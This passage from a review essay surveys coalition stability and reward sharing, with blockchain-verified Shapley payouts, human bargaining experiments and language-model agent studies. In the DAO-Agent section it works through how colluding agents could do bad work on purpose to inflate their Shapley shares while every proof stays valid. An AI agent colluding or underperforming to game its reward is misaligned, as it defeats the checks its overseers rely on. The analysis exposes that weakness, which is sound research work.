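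The problem is easier when the work itself is digital. Tian and colleagues' secure computation gives the buyer the value of each seller's data, an encrypted copy of the data, and the hash of the key that decrypts it. The buyer then locks a payment on a blockchain, and the seller can collect it only by publishing the key. If the seller doesn't publish the key by the deadline, the money goes back to the buyer. Since the same computation values and encrypts the data, a seller can't have good data valued and then deliver bad data. A seller can still back out without penalty, because the lock makes the exchange fair but doesn't force anyone to complete it.

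Xia, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DAO-Agent*, apply verified payment to a group of AI agents built on language models. The agents trade cryptocurrency together. Two analyse data, one makes the decisions, and between one and seven offer views on the market. Each agent's reward is its Shapley value, and the system works in four steps:

1. Every possible coalition carries out the trading task. The system records a hash of its outputs and a hash of its value on a blockchain. The value depends on the Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk.
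2. A coordinator checks the outputs and values against the recorded hashes and calculates each agent's Shapley value.
3. The coordinator produces a zero-knowledge proof that the payouts follow from the recorded values and add up to the full group's value.
4. A smart contract checks the proof and pays the agents.

The agents rely on the coordinator to finish the job but not to calculate the payouts honestly, since a false calculation would fail the check. The coordinator sees every agent's output, so the proof hides the agents' strategies only from everyone else. The hashes of the coalition values may not hide much either, because they don't include a random number, and anyone can hash a few thousand plausible Sharpe ratios and look for a match.

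Producing the proof took about 4 minutes for four agents and 12 minutes for ten, while checking it took about 0.36 seconds regardless of the number of agents. Xia and colleagues report a fee of about 27,000 units of gas, Ethereum's measure of computing work, for the check, compared with 28.6 million for calculating the Shapley values of ten agents on the blockchain. The 27,000 figure looks too low, because the main operations in a standard check of this type of proof (Groth16) use about 181,000 gas under the fee schedule that Ethereum adopted in 2019. Even at 181,000 gas, the saving for ten agents would be more than 99%. The comparison leaves out the recording step, which makes two entries for each of the 1,023 coalitions.

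The agents must also carry out the trading task 1,023 times, once for each possible coalition, to work out how to share the proceeds from one run. Xia and colleagues suggest sampling coalitions when there are more agents. Repeating the task takes only computing time when the agents trade on historical prices, but postmen can't deliver the same letters repeatedly.

The proof shows that the payouts match the recorded values, but not that the coalitions were scored properly or that the agents did their best. Suppose agents 2 and 3 earn 6 together, neither earns anything without the other, and agent 1 contributes nothing. The Shapley values are 0, 3 and 3. Agent 2 then makes a secret deal with agent 1 and does bad work whenever agent 1 is absent. Agents 2 and 3 now earn nothing as a pair, so all three agents appear essential and each gets 2. The colluders' joint reward rises from 3 to 4, and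 every hash and proof is still valid. Xia and colleagues state that honest participation is the best strategy for each agent, but their argument covers only agents that change an output after recording it or falsify the calculation.

*SI-ChainFL* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses exclusion instead of payment to discourage participants from using a shared model without contributing to it. Railway and weather stations train the model to forecast passenger numbers, and only those with high enough Shapley-based scores can help combine the updates and receive the finished model. Zhao and colleagues report that the system kept working when 90% of the participants were malicious, with accuracy 14 percentage points higher than a rival method. The validators have to test the stations' updates to calculate the scores, so the stations must trust the validators with those updates.

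None of these payment systems checks whether a group would do better by leaving. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) makes this point about DAO-Agent, which assumes the full coalition will form and only divides its earnings. A smart contract could run a core test before the agents sign, since DAO-Agent has already calculated the value of every coalition. If the test failed, the agents could look for a different division or a smaller group before anyone paid a deposit.

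## Do people and language models form stable coalitions?

A core test shows whether some group would gain by leaving, but not whether the group would notice or whether its members would rather keep a division they think is fair. Researchers have therefore watched people, and more recently language models, bargain in coalition games. To judge stability, some apply the core test to the result, while others time how long an agreement lasts or ask the agents whether they want to move.

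### Choosing partners and tasks

In *Threshold Task Games*, Gal, Nguyen and colleagues had 104 students in two countries play an online game about cats and fish. Each cat owns a ladder, and cats can join their ladders to reach a fish on a high ledge. A player proposes a group, a fish and a way to split the fish's value, and the group forms if everyone invited accepts. Its members then leave the game with their shares while the others keep bargaining.

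The students played 857 games with three to five players. They formed the most valuable coalition structure in 51.7% of the games and collected 87% of the highest possible value on average. They found that structure in 92% of games with one fish on offer, but in only 40% of games with four.

Gal and colleagues counted an outcome as stable if it was in the core. Of the 537 games with a non-empty core, 32.5% ended in a stable outcome, and more than half ended within 20% of one. In a game worth 10, a result is 20% away if one unit would have to move from one player to another to make it stable. They conclude that people reach approximately stable outcomes. But in about two thirds of these games, some group could have done better and couldn't act on it because coalitions were final.

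No stable division existed in some games, including one where a player seems to have bargained badly. Three players had ladders of length 15 and the fourth had one of 20. A fish worth 4 needed a combined length of 35, and a fish worth 7 needed 45. The fourth player kept refusing equal shares, so the other three took the fish worth 7 and split it 2, 3 and 2. Any three of the four could have reached that fish, so a stable division would have to give every group of three all 7 units, which is impossible. The core is therefore empty, and whoever was left out could always have drawn others away with a better offer.

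### Agreements that people can undo

In *The dynamics of coalition formation*, Tremewan and Vanberg (2015) let people break agreements at any time. They put 72 people into groups of three, which shared 12 points every second as long as at least two members agreed on the division. Each group played until it had 30 seconds' worth of payments, and everyone played 20 rounds with changing partners. Stability here means the average number of seconds an agreement lasted.

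Any two players can take all 12 points, so the core is empty, as it is for the three postmen with two letters each. These are the results for the last ten rounds:

| Division of the 12 points | Share of the time | Average duration |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 20% | 6.3 seconds |
| 6, 6, 0 | 31% | 2.0 seconds |
| Unequal, between two players | 35% | 1.6 seconds |
| Unequal, among all three | 14% | 1.4 seconds |

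The players spent two thirds of the time in agreements that gave one person nothing, but each of these soon broke down. Players mostly switched to whichever agreement gave them more at that moment. The equal three-way split lasted about three times as long as any other, and it lasted longer in later rounds than in earlier ones, so practice did not make people abandon it.

The theory partly explains this. Under the three-way split, a pair has 8 points together and could gain 4 by leaving. Under the 6, 6, 0 split, the excluded player and either of the others have 6 points together and could gain 6. The three-way split is therefore the least unstable division. A pair would still gain by breaking it, but Tremewan and Vanberg find evidence that fairness and a dislike of risk help to hold it together.

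Fairness can outweigh a strong bargaining position. In *Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining*, Lu and Stancsics (2024) had 144 people bargain by chat in groups of three, for up to five minutes at a time. All three together could earn 100 points. One player was essential, because the other two could earn nothing without that player. The essential player and one partner could together earn 10, 30 or 90, depending on the version of the game.

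| Worth of the essential player with one partner | Smallest stable share for the essential player | Nucleolus | Shapley value | Average share in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 33.3 | 36.7 | 34.2 |
| 30 | 0 | 33.3 | 43.3 | 34.9 |
| 90 | 80 | 90 | 63.3 | 40.7 |

Equal splits were the most common result in every version. An equal split is in the core as long as no pair is worth more than two thirds of the total, so most outcomes in the first two versions were stable. This is weak evidence that people look for stable divisions, because they also split equally in the third version, where outcomes were almost always outside the core. In that version, the essential player and one partner could have left and shared 90 points instead of the 67 they had together under an equal split.

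The essential player got more than 50 points only by excluding one of the others, which wasted 10 points. Many of these deals came in the last seconds, perhaps too late for the excluded player to make a better offer. In a fourth version, one player added nothing to any group but still received 20 points on average. When asked afterwards, participants strongly supported the principle that no group should be able to gain by leaving, though Lu and Stancsics caution that some may have misunderstood the question.

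Stable groupings are harder to find when members can't adjust their shares. In *Humans and the core partition* (Collins and Etemadidavan, 2022), 31 people each played two games with six computer-controlled players. The players hold left-hand and right-hand gloves. A group earns one unit for each pair it can make and must split its earnings equally. A grouping is stable if no set of players could form a new group in which they would all earn more.

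In one game, the human player could earn 2 in a pair with player G, but G could earn 2.5 with player E. The only stable grouping puts E and G together and leaves the human player in a group of four whose members each earn 1.75. The human therefore has to see that G won't stay in a pair with them. Across both games, people ended up in a group from a stable grouping about 42% of the time.

### Six language models that should have worked alone

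Guo and colleagues tested language models on a similar problem. They used six agents, two each of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, all models from 2024. In each of 2,400 episodes, the agents received a question and took turns deciding whether to stay in their group or move, until nobody wanted to move or 30 rounds had passed. Guo and colleagues counted a result as stable if it was Nash stable, meaning no single agent would prefer to move.

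| How the agents chose | Judged stable | Chance of repeating the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 28.3% | – |
| Plain prompt | 41.8% | 64% |
| Each joins the group that looks best at once | 52.1% | 71% |
| Chain-of-thought (reasoning step by step) | 58.4% | 74% |
| Several chains of thought and a majority vote | 62.7% | 79% |
| Prompt built on coalition reasoning | 73.2% | 86% |

The last prompt asks the agent to compare the members' skills, look for gaps and overlaps, estimate how well each group would do, allow for the cost of coordinating, and then choose.

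Guo and colleagues also give a formula for a group's value, so readers can check these figures. Each agent has separate scores for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. The formula takes the group's best score in each skill, averages the three, and subtracts a coordination cost of 0.15 × k^1.3 for a group of k agents. The members split the result equally.

Agent 1 has scores of 0.68, 0.73 and 0.76, which average 0.72. Working alone costs 0.15, so it is worth 0.57. Its best partner is agent 4, whose score for factual knowledge is 0.81. The pair's best scores average 0.75, but the coordination cost is now 0.37, which leaves 0.38 for the pair and 0.19 for each agent. The other agents face the same choice:

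| Group size | Most that any member can get |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 to 0.57, depending on the agent |
| 2 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.045 |
| 4 or more | Less than zero |

Any agent in a group would therefore gain by leaving it, and an agent on its own would lose by joining another. Six agents can form 203 different groupings, and only the one in which they all work alone is stable. Guo and colleagues estimate that the models choose unreliably when two values differ by less than about 0.14 to 0.22. Here every agent would lose at least 0.33 by joining a partner, which is above that range.

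With the coalition prompt, the agents ended in 2.8 groups on average. At most 36% of episodes could therefore have ended with all six agents alone, and only if every other episode ended with all six in one group. Guo and colleagues nevertheless judged 73.2% of the episodes stable, so at least about half of those ended in groupings that some members should have left. Random grouping scored 28.3% on the same measure, although it would almost never leave all six alone.

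The discrepancy comes from the way Guo and colleagues tested stability. They asked each agent three times whether it would prefer each of the other groups, or working alone, to its current one, and took the majority answer. The prompt lists the agents' skills but leaves them to judge the cost of coordination. In one episode that Guo and colleagues present as a success, agent 1 stops working alone to join agents 2 and 3. It reasons that the group's coverage of the question will rise from 0.72 to 0.83, although none of the three has a score above 0.78. By the formula, the move cuts its payoff from 0.57 to 0.04.

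Their worked example of the formula has the same gap. They compare a pair that gives its members 0.10 each with a trio that gives them 0.02, but not with working alone, which would give the first agent 0.31. They also report that any two different payoffs available to an agent are at least 0.08 apart, but agent 1 gets 0.190 with agent 4 and 0.185 with agent 3.

The percentages therefore measure how often the agents reached a grouping that all of them, when asked, said they would keep. That could help a designer who wants teams that don't keep reshuffling. But an agent that always answered "stay" would score perfectly in any group, so a prompt that scored higher may have improved the agents' reasoning or only made them less inclined to move. Guo and colleagues do report that the agents' preferences followed the formula's ranking more closely with the coalition prompt than with the plain one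 (a correlation of 0.71 versus 0.58).

The formula may also be a poor guide to which groups the agents should form. Groups answered correctly 81% of the time with the coalition prompt, 72% with the plain prompt and 58% when formed at random. If only accuracy matters, working together may have been sensible, and a test of stability would have to use each group's accuracy instead of the formula.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the same 73.2% and 58.4%, but for tests with 4, 8 and 16 agents. Guo and colleagues report 82.3% for four agents and 64.8% for eight, and by their rule of thumb sixteen agents would reach about 48%. Those three figures average about 65%, so 73.2% is unlikely to be right for both sets of tests.

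### Dividing the credit among language models

In *Shapley-Coop*, Hua, Chen and colleagues (2025) take the full group as given and ask how language models should share what it earns. In their simplest game, one agent must give up 1 to pull a lever so that the other can escape and gain 10. Neither has a reason to act alone. The Shapley value gives each agent 4.5, so the one that escapes should give the other 5.5.

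Agents using DeepSeek-V3 always failed when they couldn't negotiate and sometimes succeeded when they could negotiate freely. A prompt that asked them to consider whether their actions helped or harmed each other led them to cooperate, but the first agent to reach an agreement often got too much. The full method adds a calculation of each agent's contribution after the task and another round of bargaining. Hua and colleagues report that this method brought the payoffs close to the Shapley value.

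The calculation doesn't produce a Shapley value. Every term in the formula uses an agent's contribution to the full group, but the terms should use the agent's contributions to groups of different sizes. The weights add up to 1, so the result is just the contribution to the full group. In the lever game, that is 9 for each agent, which adds up to 18 when there is only 9 to divide. The agents probably reached the equal split by bargaining, which is easy when there are two of them and each is essential.

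Larger groups make errors harder to see. In a simulated software company, agents in six roles built a body mass index calculator. The programmer wrote 45 of the 52 lines of code and made half of the bug fixes, and the chief technology officer made two of the six design decisions. Both received 25% of the reward. By the project-management measure that Hua and colleagues use as a check, the programmer had earned 31% to 47% and the technology officer 5% to 12%. The researchers did not test whether the programmer, alone or with others, would do better by leaving.

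*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) compares language models working in pairs with the same models working alone on 32 tasks. In every pair, the stronger model's Shapley value was lower than its score alone. GPT-5 scored 0.932 alone, but its Shapley value was 0.668 when paired with a much smaller model.

The Shapley value splits a pair's loss equally, as it does a gain, so the smaller model's share was also 0.264 below its separate score, and the pair scored 0.528 less than the two separate scores combined. As with Eslami's coder and checker, no division of the pair's score could keep both models in the pair if they had different owners and enough customers. A single owner would instead compare the pair with GPT-5 alone, and by these figures the pair scored higher only if the smaller model scored more than 0.528 by itself.

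*In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026) uses the least core instead of the Shapley value to decide how to pay the creators whose work an AI system draws on. The aim is to avoid systematically underpaying any group of creators for its contribution.

### Shutting a member out

In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had one model play three representatives, each told to get the best payoff for its own group. One representative chose a plan from a fixed list, and all three voted on it. If the vote failed, each group received a known fallback payoff. Ali recorded which plans passed and whether they left any group worse off than the fallback, but did not test for stability.

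GPT-4.1 played 12 games in which three groups had conflicting interests, each one twice under each voting rule. When an offer needed two votes, 15 of the 24 offers passed, and all 15 made the third group worse off. When an offer needed all three votes, only two passed, and both benefited every group. The other 22 failed and left every group with the fallback, although each game included a plan that would have been better for all three.

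Ali then examined where the good plans were lost, using another model, Qwen3-Next-80B, and games that needed all three votes. In one of them, the representatives chose among these plans:

| Plan | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested by group 2 | 51 | 58 | 60 | 169 |
| Offered by group 1 | 77 | 33 | 71 | 181 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 | 154 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 125 |

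Group 2 voted against the offer, and everyone got the fallback. With side payments, the groups could have accepted group 1's plan and shared its higher total, so that each received 4 more than under group 2's request. Without them, group 1 had to give up its favourite plan to get any deal. Under majority rule, that plan would have been stable even though it left group 2 worse off than no deal, because groups 1 and 3 both prefer it to all the others.

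In all 60 games of the final experiment, the representative whose group stood to lose asked for a plan that benefited everyone. The proposer offered such a plan only 6 times. When it could also see how many groups would gain from each plan, it offered one 31 times in 60. All 37 of these offers passed, and the group that stood to lose rejected the other 83. Two of the four plans benefited everyone, so a proposer choosing at random would have offered one about 30 times in 60. Showing the counts therefore only raised the model to the level of chance, though a proposer that granted the request would have succeeded every time.

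The power to make offers also matters for people. In the game with the cats, players who made at least one proposal earned more than they could alone in 75% of cases, compared with 61% for those who made none. People also shut others out when a majority could take everything, as GPT-4.1 did. But the people in the laboratory often went back to an equal split, and some paid a player who contributed nothing. Ali's representatives were instructed to maximise their own group's payoff, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a language model would show the same restraint without that instruction.

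Guo, Hua and Ali, with their colleagues, each got considerably different results when they changed what the agents read before choosing, so their figures depend as much on the prompt as on the model. All three used models released in 2025 or earlier. *Digital Pantheon* (2026) has language models play Flemish political parties negotiating a government after the 2019 election. It compares their agreement with the one the real parties signed, which tests how realistic the bargaining is but not whether any party would do better by walking out.
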